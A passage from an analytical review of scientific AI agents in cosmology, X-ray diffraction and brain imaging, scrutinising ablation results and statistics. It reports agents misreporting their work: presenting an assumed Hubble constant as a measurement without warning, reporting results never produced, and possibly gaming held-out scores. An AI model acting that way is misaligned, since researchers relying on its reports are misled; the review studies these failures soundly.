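Replacing a single call with an agent that had no documentation mostly turned crashes into silent errors. Code failures fell from 91% of runs to 38%, but about 47% of the agent's runs ended in a wrong computation, so at most 15% could have been correct. Of the runs that produced a curve, about three quarters had acceptable inputs but wrong numbers. Compiler feedback had a similar effect in the Lean study.

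Documentation reduced both kinds of error. With it, only 4% of runs failed to produce a usable file, and average parameter accuracy rose from 0.54 to 0.95. Twelve of the 14 tasks had an average score of about 0.98, so there can have been few silent errors on them.

Rawat and Flek report a roughly sixfold improvement, from 0.15 for the agent without the documentation to 0.85 for the same agent with it. Their abstract compares 0.85 with a score of about 0 "without context", but that score comes from the single model call, which lacked the whole harness as well as the documentation.

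The difference is too large to be chance. Counting tasks rather than runs is safest because of the design effect. Without documentation, the agent scored 0.63 on task 8 and below 0.30 on every other task, so the documentation must have helped on at least 12 of the 14. Even if it had hurt on the other two, p would be only about 0.01. It is less certain that the gain would be as large on other problems, because CMBAgent's developers wrote the original ones and may have favoured those that depend on details in the manual.

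### Two tasks that failed even with the manual

On task 10, the agent with documentation scored 0.09. Most runs left out the option raw_cl=True, so CAMB returned the scaled power D instead of the raw power C. The two differ by a factor of ℓ(ℓ + 1)/2π, which is about 100,000 at ℓ = 800. Gandhi and colleagues describe the opposite mistake. Every run also omitted the contribution that gravitational waves from the early universe make to one type of polarisation.

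In Task 14, the agent had to calculate how well delensing would work at each angular scale. Delensing removes the distortions caused by matter bending the radiation on its way to us. The agent calculated the values correctly but then averaged them into one number, and it scored 0.02. A constant has zero covariance with any curve, so its concordance coefficient is zero.

Rawat and Flek attribute both failures to how the agent built its output, since it had called CAMB correctly and the documentation does not prescribe units or further processing for these quantities. An agent can learn from a manual what a function returns, but the quantity to report and its form depend on the question. An ordinary deterministic check could have rejected the column of identical values in task 14, although nobody tested one.

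With documentation, most of the remaining errors were therefore silent. About 4% of runs failed to deliver a usable curve, while these two tasks alone made up 14% of runs, nearly all of which went wrong.

### Which base model the systems used

Rawat and Flek write in their conclusion that all three systems used GPT-4o-mini, but in describing the experiment, they write that the single call used GPT-4o-mini and both versions of CMBAgent ran with default settings. By default, CMBAgent uses models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to its page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. AG2 (2025), the project whose software coordinates CMBAgent's agents, listed GPT-4o-mini for simple tasks but o3-mini or Gemini 2.5 Pro for coding.

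If Rawat and Flek kept the defaults, a stronger coding model could explain part of the rise from 0 to 0.15. Model differences could also affect the most important comparison, from 0.15 to 0.85, because the documentation comes with an extra agent that may have its own base model.

An earlier test by CMBAgent's developers makes this less worrying. Xu and colleagues ran the documentation agent on Gemini 2.5 Pro and compared it with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro without documentation, on 14 CAMB problems with ten attempts each. The comparison with Gemini 2.5 Pro keeps the base model the same. On the last three problems, all three models consistently failed without documentation and the agent did much better, so the benefit is not limited to GPT-4o-mini. Their agent also did much better on problem 14 than Rawat and Flek's did on what appears to be the same task, perhaps because the model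 or the grading differed.

GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and even Gemini 2.5 Pro is now an old one. Current models have probably learned more about CAMB in training, so they would start well above 0.15 and have less to gain from documentation. Task 8 supports this, since Rawat and Flek attribute the agent's relatively good score there to the function being called in a common way, which the model could know without the manual. The benefit of documentation could stay large for a laboratory's private code or a library that changed last month. It also depends on the kind of knowledge, since written procedures helped only a little in the X-ray diffraction study discussed next.

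### Four research problems

For the second half of their study, Rawat and Flek switched to the planning-and-control mode and gave CMBAgent four problems in astrophysics, with five runs each. They compared its estimates with published values. The parameter recovery score for one estimate is

1 − |estimate − published value| / (3 × published standard error),

with a minimum of 0. An estimate that is one standard error off gets 0.67, and one that is three or more off gets nothing.

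| Problem | Completed runs | Parameter recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Supernova distances | 4 of 5 | 0.97 |
| Rotation of the galaxy NGC 3198 | 5 of 5 | 0.05 |
| Masses and radii of exoplanets | 5 of 5 | 0.73 |
| Strong gravitational lenses | 1 of 5 | 0.00 |

In the galaxy problem, the agent had to infer the mass of the surrounding dark matter halo and how strongly it is concentrated towards the centre. A heavy, diffuse halo and a lighter, compact one can produce similar rotation speeds. The five mass estimates differed by a factor of up to about 800, and three runs gave concentrations that were physically implausible or stuck at the edge of the permitted range. In the example Rawat and Flek show, the fitted curve still looks acceptable. In one run the agent noted that the two parameters had elongated contours, a sign of this trade-off, but it did not warn in any run that its estimates were unreliable.

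The exoplanet score of 0.73 reflects a good run rather than an average one. The agent fitted one slope for Neptune-like planets, another for Jupiter-like planets, and the mass at which the relation changes. The first slope was stable, but estimates of that mass ranged from 118 to 203 times that of Earth, and one run reported it on a scale that could not be compared with the others. Applying the recovery formula to the reported estimates gives about 0.75 and 0.69 for the two best runs and 0.18 for another.

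The score of 0.00 for gravitational lenses is too low for the one run that finished. That run estimated a ratio of 1.05 between two measures of how fast stars move in the lensing galaxies, which is only 3% above the published value of 1.019 ± 0.008, but nearly four standard errors away. The other four runs produced no usable output, which is a more serious failure, but the score covers only completed runs.

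Rawat and Flek describe these problems as an ablation of the task conditions. In two, the data leave some parameters poorly determined, and the other two require long chains of steps. But the problems also differ in their data, physics and number of parameters, and one of the two with poorly determined parameters has the highest score. The study shows several ways the agent can go wrong but does not isolate their causes.

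### A Hubble constant that the data could not provide

The supernova score of 0.97 covers one parameter, the dark energy density Ω. In the run that Rawat and Flek print in full, the agent also reported a Hubble constant (the present expansion rate of the universe) of 69.99 ± 0.34 kilometres per second per megaparsec. It presented both values as equally reliable, although supernovae alone cannot determine the Hubble constant.

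Type Ia supernovae all have nearly the same true brightness, so the ones that look fainter are farther away. If M is the true brightness and m the apparent one, both in magnitudes (where larger means fainter), then

m = M + 5 log₁₀(d / 10 parsecs).

The distance d equals (c/H) × F(z, Ω), where c is the speed of light, H the Hubble constant, z the redshift, and F a function that doesn't contain H. Substituting this gives

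m = (M − 5 log₁₀ H) + 5 log₁₀ F(z, Ω) + a constant.

M and H appear only together, in the first bracket. Raising H from 70 to 73 lowers the bracket by 0.09, and making M fainter by 0.09 restores it, so the predicted brightness of every supernova is unchanged. The shape of the curve still determines Ω, but adding more supernovae cannot separate M from H. *Supernovae as cosmological probes* (2015) explains the usual solution, which is to assume a reasonable value for H, such as 70, and fit M.

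According to Rawat and Flek, the agent's Hubble constant merely reflects its prior, the assumption before seeing the data that every value from 50 to 90 was equally likely. This explains the answer of 70, the midpoint of that range, but not the uncertainty of ± 0.34, because the prior's standard deviation is 40/√12, or about 11.5.

The data file is a more likely source. It lists distance moduli, m − M, so someone had already chosen M to calculate them. For this collection of 580 supernovae, *On the concordance of cosmological data* (2017) gives M as about −19.3 when H is 70. An agent that uses the listed distances unchanged will get 70 back. Its error bar will also be small. If each distance modulus is uncertain by about 0.2 magnitudes, the average is uncertain by 0.2/√580 ≈ 0.008, or about 0.3 in H.

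Under either explanation, the agent presented an assumption as a measurement. But a reviewer who only compared the result with the prior would have seen that the result was much narrower, and might have concluded that the data had narrowed it. To catch the mistake, the reviewer would need to know how the distances in the file were made.

The prompt was also at fault. Rawat and Flek count fitting H as an unauthorised change to the task, yet their prompt specifies a model "with two free parameters", H and Ω. The agent did what the prompt asked and failed to warn that half of it was impossible. The prompt closely follows the one Xu and colleagues used in a demonstration that they counted as solved. In that run, the final plan had been through the plan reviewer, and its last step was for the researcher agent to discuss any tension between the fitted H and other measurements. That comparison is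 meaningless when H comes from a convention, so neither the planner nor the reviewer had noticed the problem.

### Tests of planning and of reviewing plots

Rawat and Flek never ran the four research problems without planning, so the planner's effect on those results is unknown. Xu and colleagues did compare the two modes, on 50 short Python problems from the DS-1000 benchmark. The one-shot mode solved 33 and planning-and-control solved 39. By the McNemar test, this difference is significant only if planning-and-control solved every problem that the one-shot mode solved (p = 0.03). If it failed on just one of them, p rises to 0.07. The published table gives only totals, so it doesn't show whether the difference is significant. The planning mode also includes the plan reviewer and makes extra model calls, so any improvement may not be due to the plan itself. These problems are also too short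 to show whether a plan helps an agent stay on task during a long analysis.

Gandhi and colleagues used ten tasks that are closer to research. Each gave the agent a standard model and a dataset generated from a different model, which the agent had to identify. GPT-4.1 solved two tasks when the coding agents worked alone. With planning and control, and a researcher agent that read printed statistics, it solved four, including one of the original two. Adding a dedicated reviewer that also read only text raised the total to five. When the reviewer could look at plots, the total was seven with GPT-4o as the reviewer and eight with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

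The full system probably helped. Its best version solved six tasks that GPT-4.1 had failed with the coding agents alone, and failed none that they had solved (p = 0.03). The evidence that plots helped is much weaker, because seeing them changed the outcome on only two tasks with GPT-4o and three with Gemini, and each task was run only once (p = 0.5 and 0.25). All ten datasets also departed from the standard model, so a reviewer that always asked for further investigation would always have been right.

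The plot reviewer caught the doubly scaled spectrum. Before looking at the figure, the system had written down what to expect, including a first peak near ℓ = 220 with a height of about 5,600 square microkelvins. A second agent then traced the discrepancy to one line of code. This method works when an error makes the result look implausible, but in the supernova problem the fitted curve matches the data and 70 is about the value most cosmologists would expect.

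## X-ray diffraction: checks, review and domain procedures removed one at a time

Researchers use powder X-ray diffraction to identify the crystals in a sample and determine how their atoms are arranged. Wu and Sun (2027), in *AutoXRD*, built an agent for this analysis and removed six of its parts, one at a time. Checks and a final review seemed to help a great deal and written procedures very little, whereas a manual accounted for nearly all the improvement in the CAMB calculations. However, the ablation was small, and a larger study in the same field suggests a different conclusion.

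### Fitting a whole diffraction pattern

A crystal consists of a small block of atoms, the unit cell, repeated in every direction. A powdered crystal scatters X-rays strongly at certain angles, so the detector records a curve with peaks. The size and shape of the unit cell determine the positions of the peaks, and the atoms inside it determine their heights. The measurement compresses a three-dimensional structure into one curve, and many peaks overlap.

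Rietveld refinement deals with the overlap by fitting the whole curve at once. The analyst proposes a structure, and software calculates the curve it would produce and adjusts the parameters until the calculated curve is as close as possible to the measured one. Some parameters describe the crystal. Others describe the background, the shape of the peaks and small errors in the instrument. The usual measure of the remaining mismatch is

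R_wp = √[ Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ wᵢyᵢ² ],

where yᵢ is the measured intensity at the i-th angle, ŷᵢ the calculated one, and wᵢ a weight that is larger for more precise points. Lower values mean a better fit.

Different parameters can affect the diffraction pattern in similar ways. For example, a misaligned instrument and a slightly different unit cell both shift the peaks. If the software adjusts both at once, it can settle on a wrong combination that fits well. Crystallographers therefore let the parameters vary in stages and look at the curves after each one.

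### Good fits from wrong structures

R_wp can also fall for reasons unrelated to the crystal, such as a higher background. With the usual weight of 1/yᵢ, an error of 30 counts at a point with 100 counts gives an R_wp of 30%. If the background adds another 900 counts at that point, the same error gives 3%.

A structure can also fit the data well and still be wrong. Buchsbaum and Schmidt (2007), in *Rietveld refinement of a wrong crystal structure*, fitted the structure of one form of the pigment quinacridone to the pattern of another form. They got a good fit and a plausible-looking structure, but the unit cell, molecular shape and packing were all wrong. Refinement searches only near its starting structure, as *Crystal structure of copper perchlorophthalocyanine analysed by 3D electron diffraction* explains, so a wrong starting structure can still lead to an acceptable fit. Schlesinger, Fitterer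 and colleagues (2022), in *Ambiguous structure determination from powder data*, started from about 21 million random structures for a related pigment and ended with four very different ones that all fitted the same pattern. Altomare (2022), in *Solving molecular compounds from powder diffraction data*, considered all four worthy of publication. The pattern was poor, with only a few sharp peaks, and good data rarely fit such different structures.

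Automatic refinement can improve the fit while reducing the number of correct structures. In *Verifiable pXRD*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) refined structures proposed by PXRDGen, a generative model, for 100 simulated patterns with known answers. Among the 76 first proposals that completed refinement, the median R_wp, a measure of the misfit between calculated and observed patterns, fell from 93.79% to 51.60%. However, the number of correct first proposals fell from 47 to 32. Numerical problems in the refinement procedure may explain part of this loss.

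Even so, researchers often judge agents by R_wp, because real samples have no reference answer to compare against. *Rongzai agent* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent with two human specialists on five neutron diffraction patterns, and the agent reached a lower R_wp on three. The comparison used the best of four base models for each sample, which favours the agent. The starting structures were already known, so the agent was very unlikely to go as wrong as in the quinacridone case, but a lower R_wp does not show that its final parameters were more accurate than the specialists'.

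### AutoXRD's acceptance rule

In AutoXRD, the base model plans the analysis using ten written procedures, and established programs do the fitting. For a structured refinement step, the agent must name the parameters it wants to adjust, cite its evidence and predict what will change. For example, if all the peaks sit slightly too far to the right, the agent may propose correcting the instrument's zero point and predict how much the offset will shrink. If R_wp falls but the offset stays, the step fails because the predicted change did not occur.

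Ordinary code first rejects steps that no one should try. It does not allow the agent to adjust the zero point together with the unit cell, for example. The fitting program then runs, and the new state must pass three tests:

1. It must stay within fixed limits. It may introduce no new physical violation, R_wp may rise by at most 2% of its value, the unexplained-peak ratio by at most 0.02, and no two parameters may have a correlation above 0.98.
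2. Every diagnostic that the agent named must move in the predicted direction by at least the predicted amount.
3. The overall utility U must rise.

Wu and Sun define the utility as

U = −[ R_wp/R_exp + 2R + 3Q + 0.002K + 10·max(C − 0.90, 0) + 10V ],

where R_exp is the R_wp that counting noise alone would leave, R a score for patterns in the remaining mismatch, Q the unexplained-peak ratio, K the number of parameters, C the largest correlation between two parameters and V the number of physical violations. In a hypothetical step, the agent frees six more parameters:

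| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| R_wp/R_exp | 2.00 | 1.80 |
| R | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Q | 0.100 | 0.115 |
| K | 20 | 26 |
| C | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| V | 0 | 0 |
| **U** | **−2.94** | **−3.06** |

The fit is 10% better and the step stays within the limits, but the rule rejects the step because two parameters have become hard to tell apart. When the fitting program does not report correlations, the formula sets the correlation term to zero, U becomes −2.76, and the rule accepts the same step if the predictions hold.

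The rule has other gaps. It compares each state only with the one before, so small increases in the unexplained-peak ratio can add up over many steps. The agent chooses its own predictions, and the minimum effect can be zero. None of the three tests uses the true structure, so the wrong quinacridone structure might well have passed, since it fit the data well and its chemistry was sensible. The rule also does not apply to analysis code that the agent writes itself, and Wu and Sun do not report how many steps were subject to the rule.

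### 134 tasks and ten models

Wu and Sun's benchmark, XRDBench, has two tracks. One contains 100 questions about diffraction data and refinement decisions, 70 of them with generated inputs. The other contains 34 end-to-end workflows on measured patterns, in which the agent must run the analysis and deliver files and a report. Ten base models attempted every task inside AutoXRD, for a total of 1,340 runs. They averaged 61.9 out of 100 on the questions and 53.7 on the workflows.

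Models were good at judging finished fits, averaging 81 on questions about whether to accept a result, but in one case nine of the ten accepted a fit with a lower R_wp even though a new unexplained peak had appeared. AutoXRD includes a tool that compares fits before and after a step, but Wu and Sun do not report whether the models called it. The models averaged only 44 on whether a proposed step was admissible, and all ten failed the high-risk cases, such as adjusting the zero point together with the unit cell. AutoXRD's code rejects that combination every time, which supports Pan and colleagues' policy of putting knowledge in code. But the answer key for these questions comes from a deterministic validator, so the scores partly measure agreement with AutoXRD's own rules.

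Of the 340 end-to-end runs, 46 (13.5%) failed validation, which tests whether the agent really ran the analysis and whether the result is physically possible. Half of these failures were Rietveld refinements. Of the remaining 294 runs, 72 (24.5%) left out required outputs. Some of the 222 complete runs still gave wrong results, but Wu and Sun do not count how many.

Validation can miss large errors in indexing, the task of working out the unit cell from the peak positions. Eighteen of 20 runs passed validation and 16 delivered every file, but numerical accuracy averaged 26.9 out of 100. Three models passed validation on all 34 workflows but averaged only 74 to 81 points, so validation caught none of their remaining errors.

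### Six parts removed one at a time

Wu and Sun ran the ablation on the question track with one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, a low-cost model from OpenAI.

| Part removed | Questions | Without it | Full system | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result acceptance checks | 10 | 72.50 | 90.00 | +17.5 |
| Final scientific review | 10 | 62.71 | 79.80 | +17.1 |
| Domain procedures | 10 | 66.66 | 69.14 | +2.5 |
| Pattern quality control | 20 | 74.07 | 75.65 | +1.6 |
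| Residual reasoning | 10 | 88.35 | 89.62 | +1.3 |
| Staged refinement | 10 | 40.55 | 41.68 | +1.1 |

The researchers conclude that every part contributes and that explicit verification protects best against scientific errors. The agent does the final review itself by following written instructions, so they did not test a separate reviewer agent.

The full system's score ranges from 41.68 to 90.00 across the rows, so the rows use different questions. Any ranking of the parts therefore also reflects differences between the question sets. For example, the system scored 88.35 without residual reasoning, so adding it could have raised the score on those questions by at most 11.65 points, however useful it was.

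Wu and Sun don't report intervals for these gains or results for single questions. An average gain of 17.5 points could come from all ten answers improving by about that much, which would be convincing, or from two answers improving by 87.5 points each and eight staying the same, in which case a paired t-test gives p ≈ 0.17. The direction of the results is slightly better evidence than their size. If no part had any effect and the six comparisons were independent, all six would be positive only one time in 64.

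The grading is another reason to doubt the two large gains. The benchmark's result-acceptance questions test whether an agent can tell if a candidate fit passes validation. If Wu and Sun used these questions to evaluate the acceptance checks, they removed the code closest to the answer key. Luna also graded the written answers, including its own. General leniency would cancel out because Luna graded both versions, but Luna was instructed to reward cited evidence and completeness, which a final review would tend to add.

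The small gain from domain procedures is also hard to interpret because AutoXRD has further written procedures for pattern quality control, residual diagnosis and staged refinement, so an agent that loses one source of domain knowledge keeps the others. In the CAMB study, by contrast, the agent without documentation had no substitute for it. Wu and Sun do not say which of the ten procedures each removal took away.

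### Whether a rerun would give the same scores

With Luna, the full system scored 80 on the ten result-acceptance questions in the main results, but 90 in the acceptance-check row of the ablation. It scored 80.0 and 83.1 on the two sets of residual questions in the main results, but 89.62 in the residual-reasoning row of the ablation. If the questions were the same, running the system again changed its score by up to ten points, which is more than half of the largest gain in the ablation and several times each of the four small gains.

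Wu and Sun do not say which questions they used, but they seem not to have simply run the same ones once more. Result-acceptance questions are scored all or nothing, so ten of them in a single run can average 70 or 80 but not 72.50. Several runs could produce that figure, and so could questions with partial credit, such as the ten about refinement histories, on which Luna scored 92.5 in the main results. The gap between 80 and 90 is therefore a reason for caution, but it cannot be used to estimate run-to-run variation.

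Chen and colleagues provide such an estimate for a different agent in the same field. One version of their written guidance scored 82.19 on six synthetic problems in its first run. The average over three runs was 74.07, so the two repeats averaged about 70. Some decline was likely because they had picked this version after a good first run.

The ablation also did not cover the end-to-end workflows, and question scores only moderately predict workflow scores. Across the ten models, the correlation between the two scores was 0.56, and 10 of the 45 pairs of models ranked in the opposite order on the workflows. Some of AutoXRD's parts probably help Luna answer questions about diffraction, and the acceptance checks and the final review are the best candidates. The ablation does not show that domain procedures matter less, or that any part lowers the error rate of a complete analysis.

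### A larger test with known structures

Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model than Luna, 200 simulated patterns and counted how often it found the true structure. They added parts cumulatively instead of removing them.

| Version | Correct structures |
|---|---|
| Single call without tools | 27% |
| Coding agent with general scientific software | 52% |
| Crystallography programs added | 57% |
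| 139-word guide and simpler program interface added | 69% |

The first step multiplied token use by nearly 40, so its effect combines those of the harness and the larger token budget. The crystallography programs added ten correct structures out of 200. By the McNemar test, that gain is significant only if the two versions' results differed on at most 20 problems, which is unlikely with agents that vary this much. The last step added 24 correct structures. That gain is very unlikely to be due to chance, because it would be significant even if the number of differing results were close to the maximum possible. A larger token budget doesn't explain it either, because average token use fell.

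The guide contains very little crystallography. It specifies which files count as an answer and includes instructions to write out each surviving candidate as a complete structure, with every atom's position, and to check that the files read back correctly. A second agent wrote the guide after comparing attempts at 50 other problems with the true structures. Two of the CAMB tasks failed for lack of similar guidance.

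Chen and colleagues also compared a reviewer agent with a plain cut-off on R_wp. After each of 200 attempts by the best version, the reviewer decided whether to stop or try again. The right structure was present in 141 of these attempts. With its original prompt, the reviewer made 126 correct decisions, while a cut-off of 5.924% gave 127. After tuning on labelled examples, the reviewer made 155, while a cut-off of 6.66% gave 149. Chen and colleagues chose both cut-offs afterwards so that they approved as many wrong structures as the reviewer did, which favours the cut-off. But the tuned reviewer's lead of six correct decisions reaches p = 0.03 only if the reviewer was right every time the two methods disagreed.

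Both methods were useful as filters. The right structure was missing from 29.5% of all attempts but from about 6% of those the tuned reviewer approved, and the cut-off did nearly as well. R_wp is unusually informative here because the simulated patterns had no background and each came from a single crystal structure.

### When the best fit misses a compound

Real samples are often mixtures. Chen and colleagues tested two domain modules on 15 patterns measured from mixtures. One module consisted of 331 words of guidance and a tool that searches for similar known structures. The other was a set of laboratory files, with a description of the samples and the code for simulating and scoring patterns. According to a published analysis, one sample contained a strontium compound, but the agent's library did not include that compound's structure.

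| Version | Average R_wp, 15 patterns | Found the strontium compound |
|---|---|---|
| Neither module | 7.90% | 0 of 9 attempts |
| Guidance and search tool | 6.71% | 3 of 9 |
| Laboratory files | 5.98% | 0 of 9 |
| Both modules | 6.49% | 5 of 9 |

Guidance lowers R_wp by 1.2 points when the agent lacks the laboratory files but raises it by 0.5 points when it has them. Chen and colleagues suggest that the guidance leads the agent to make choices that suited the synthetic problems, such as a simple background. Part of the improvement in fit may also come from the agent working longer, since the version with neither module took 27 minutes on average and the others took 50 to 67.

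A designer who looked only at R_wp would choose the version with only the laboratory files, which never found the compound. Chen and colleagues added six of the nine attempts per version after noticing this difference. In those six, the versions with guidance found the compound in 5 of 12 attempts and the versions without it in 0 of 12 (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.04). All the attempts used a single sample, and the published analysis used as the reference could be wrong.

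## Brain imaging: one agent compared with a team

AutoXRD leaves a whole analysis to a single agent, which also does the final review. *Towards a Virtual Neuroscientist* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes NEXUS, which divides the analysis of brain scans among five agents. When the researchers merged the five into one, the merged agent made more than three times as many errors and repaired a smaller share of them. But it finished nine of its ten runs, and in larger comparisons on other tasks a single agent often does better than a team.

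### From raw scans to a diagnosis

NEXUS starts with a folder of magnetic resonance images and a request in plain language. In one task, it must build a program that distinguishes people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people by their brain anatomy, using scans from the public ADNI collection. In the other, the program must recognise attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) using functional scans, which track changes in blood oxygen over time, from the ADHD-200 collection. Each task uses scans from 200 people. NEXUS builds the program using scans from 160 of these people, and Han and colleagues test it on scans from the other 40.

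For the anatomical scans, a typical analysis has five steps:

1. Reject scans that movement or noise has spoiled.
2. Remove the skull from each image.
3. Separate grey matter from white matter and fluid.
4. Warp every brain to a standard template, so that a given position means the same place in each one.
5. Train a classifier on the amount of grey matter at each position.

Functional scans also need correction for head movement, and the classifier uses correlations between the activity of different brain regions. In both cases, an early mistake affects every later step. If step 2 removes part of the brain along with the skull, the missing tissue can look like the effect of a disease.

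A supervisor agent acts as the planner and assigns work to four specialists. One inspects the files and labels, one processes the images, one reviews image quality and one trains the classifier. The specialists communicate only with the supervisor. All five agents run on GPT-5.2, and a Gemini model examines the images during quality control.

The domain module is a library of 41 ready-made operations, such as removing the skull from a scan with a particular program. Each comes with a card that describes its inputs and outputs. The agents write code that combines these operations, so they can loop over all the scans or process several at once. Before a specialist starts, a separate model call selects the relevant operations from its library, using their names and short descriptions. Only the full cards for those operations go into the specialist's prompt.

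### Four versions of NEXUS with a part missing

Han and colleagues tested each version five times per dataset, on subsets of 20 people. Every run had a limit of 500 steps and 12 hours. They counted an error as recovered if the system fixed it without human help.

| Version | ADHD-200: errors | Recovered | Runs completed | ADNI: errors | Recovered | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 6 | 100% | 5 of 5 | 5 | 100% | 5 of 5 |
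| Single agent | 22 | 45% | 4 of 5 | 16 | 31% | 5 of 5 |
| Whole library in each prompt | 21 | 57% | 5 of 5 | 17 | 59% | 5 of 5 |
| Direct tool calls instead of code | 28 | 29% | 0 of 5 | 26 | 31% | 0 of 5 |
| No ready-made operations | 47 | 34% | 1 of 5 | 42 | 21% | 1 of 5 |

Code and ready-made operations made the largest difference. Without one or the other, only 2 of 20 runs finished, far too few to be chance. However, all 18 failures reached the 12-hour limit, and the full system once needed 11.6 hours. Some of the failed runs might have finished with more time, so the completion rate partly measures speed.

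The evidence on the single agent is less clear. A permutation test on the error counts of individual runs gives p ≈ 0.05 for ADNI and 0.06 for ADHD-200, so the extra errors are unlikely to be due to chance when the two datasets are considered together. The number of completed runs hardly changed.

Han and colleagues also sorted the errors into eight types. The single agent was prone to "state drift", such as bringing back people it had already excluded, and to hallucination, such as reporting results it had never produced. Agents given the whole library in each prompt misused operations and ignored instructions more often. Agents that called tools directly ran out of time or memory and ran steps in the wrong order. Agents without ready-made operations wrote faulty scripts and wrong commands, and passed on files that did not suit the next step. The single agent's errors are the most worrying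 for science, because training a classifier on excluded scans produces no warning that anything is wrong.

It is less certain that the division into roles prevented these errors. When each prompt contained the whole library, the team made 38 errors in ten runs, as many as the single agent. A single agent has to cover every stage, so its prompt probably described most of the library too. If so, long prompts could explain much of the increase in errors, although the team recovered from 22 of its errors and the single agent from 15. Testing a single agent that loaded the relevant cards at each stage would have separated the two explanations, but Han and colleagues did not do this.

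All versions had the same budget limits, but the single agent wrote only about a fifth as much text as the full system and cost about $4 per run instead of $6. It may have made more errors partly because it did less work, including less checking.

### Completed runs with unrepaired errors

A run counts as complete if it delivers a processing pipeline, a trained classifier and a prediction script. All five single-agent runs on ADNI were complete, but each contained at least one error that the agent never repaired, with 11 such errors in total. Han and colleagues did not test the predictions of the reduced versions, so it is unknown how many of the 11 errors affected the results.

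The recovery rate has a similar weakness because it covers only errors that somebody found. Han and colleagues do not say who counted the errors, or whether that person knew which version produced them.

In two of NEXUS's own runs, the pipeline finished but most of its output failed inspection. The first run processed functional scans from ten people and produced every expected file, but the quality control agent rejected all ten because the brains did not line up with the template. The second processed anatomical scans from ten people without crashing, but eight failed, mostly because the pipeline had removed too much tissue along with the skull. The inspection itself is hard to validate because human experts also disagree with each other. Three raters passed 71%, 98% and 91% of the same 160 images of separated brain tissue.

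Han and colleagues tested the full system's predictions on the 40 people it had not seen. Its average AUC was 0.656 for ADHD and 0.930 for Alzheimer's disease, compared with 0.626 and 0.906 for the best standard pipeline. With only 40 people, an AUC near 0.65 has a standard error of about 0.09, so the lead on ADHD could easily be due to chance. Even a real improvement would not prove that the method was sound, because, as *Automating ML for Science* (2026) warns, an agent can raise its score on held-out data with a scientifically dubious method. For instance, a classifier could learn to recognise the scanner of a hospital that contributed more patients than healthy people.

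### Six kinds of task

NEXUS is one system with one base model, so it cannot show whether teams are more reliable in general. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. All the systems had the same tools and task prompts. In an independent team, three agents work separately and another agent joins their answers without checking them. A central team has an orchestrator that assigns the work and checks the results. In a debating team, three agents discuss the task as equals. A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but its agents can also talk to each other.

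The table gives average success rates across models.

| Benchmark | Task | Single agent | Central team | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Financial research | 34.9% | 63.1% | 63.1% (central) |
| Workbench | Office work with 16 tools | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% (debating) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% (debating) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software repair | 52.2% | 50.6% | 51.1% (hybrid) |
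| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% (independent) |
| PlanCraft | Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 34.6% (hybrid) |

Teams did best in finance, where one agent can read company filings while another follows the news. They did worst in PlanCraft, where each action depends on the one before. The single agent looked up the recipe for a wall, placed the stone and crafted the wall. A centrally coordinated team split the recipe, inventory and crafting work among three agents, although the first two jobs needed almost no work.

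Brain imaging analysis is also largely a chain of dependent steps, so these results would suggest using a single agent, but the NEXUS ablation favours a team. The length of the runs may explain the difference. Kim and colleagues' trials used about 4,800 reasoning tokens on average, while a typical run in the NEXUS ablation sent about two million tokens to its models, which gives an agent much more to lose track of.

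The budgets in Kim and colleagues' study may not have been equal either. They write that they matched the total reasoning tokens. But the single agent and the central team had nearly the same overall success rate (46.6% and 46.3%), and the single agent had three times as many successes per thousand tokens. If they had used the same number of tokens, their successes per thousand tokens would also have been nearly equal. The listed settings also allow a single agent ten steps, but a central team's three workers up to 45 in total. If the teams did use more tokens, their losses are stronger evidence against using teams, and their gain in finance is weaker evidence for it.

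From these results, Kim and colleagues derive a rule that adding agents stops helping once a single agent solves about 45% of tasks. The relevant term in their statistical model has p = 0.004 if all 260 combinations of model, system and benchmark are treated as independent, but p = 0.105 after correcting for the fact that they come from only six benchmarks. The statistical model also wrongly predicted that the hybrid team would be best on BrowseComp-Plus for each of three newer base models.

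*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) tested the rule on customer-service tasks. Where the rule predicted that a team would do better, teams did worse than a single agent under a token limit and at best matched it without one. With GPT-5-mini on retail tasks, the team scored 28 points lower than the single agent, and 82% of that loss came from conversations in which the token budget ran out.

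### How errors spread through a team

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and central teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, based on the text of the logs, of how much extra work coordination failures cause. They do not measure how often teams fail. A single agent failed on 53.4% of tasks overall, compared with 63.0% for independent teams (1.18 times as often) and 53.7% for central teams. The amplification figure did not help predict success once the statistical model included other properties of the teams (p = 0.66).

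The breakdown by type of error is more useful for data analysis. The baseline rate of failing to use an established fact was 15.8–25.2%. It fell to 8.3% with central teams but stayed at 24.1% with independent teams. Accumulated numerical errors fell much less, from 20.9–24.1% to 18.3% with central teams, and rose to 26.4% with hybrid teams. Agents in hybrid teams also misunderstood messages or interfered with each other's work in 12.4% of cases, compared with 1.8% for central teams. An orchestrator therefore seems to detect omissions better than numerical errors.

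### Problems in solar physics

*Reasoning With a Star* (Lee, Spiewak and Walsh, 2025) tested multi-agent reasoning on a dataset of 158 problems from a summer school about the Sun and its effects on the planets. The answers are numbers with units, formulas or short statements. A single call to Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 35.44% of the problems. Four designs that used the same model but divided the work into roles solved between 39.52% and 44.31%. The design that scored highest on this dataset kept a record of assumptions and requirements, but it was the weakest of the four on school mathematics.

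The published percentages suggest that the comparison used two different sets of problems. The single call's score matches 56 correct answers out of 158. Each of the four team scores matches a whole number of correct answers out of 167, but none does out of 158. If the two sets are treated as separate samples, the best design's nine-point lead over the single call has a p-value of about 0.10, without correcting for having picked the best of four designs.

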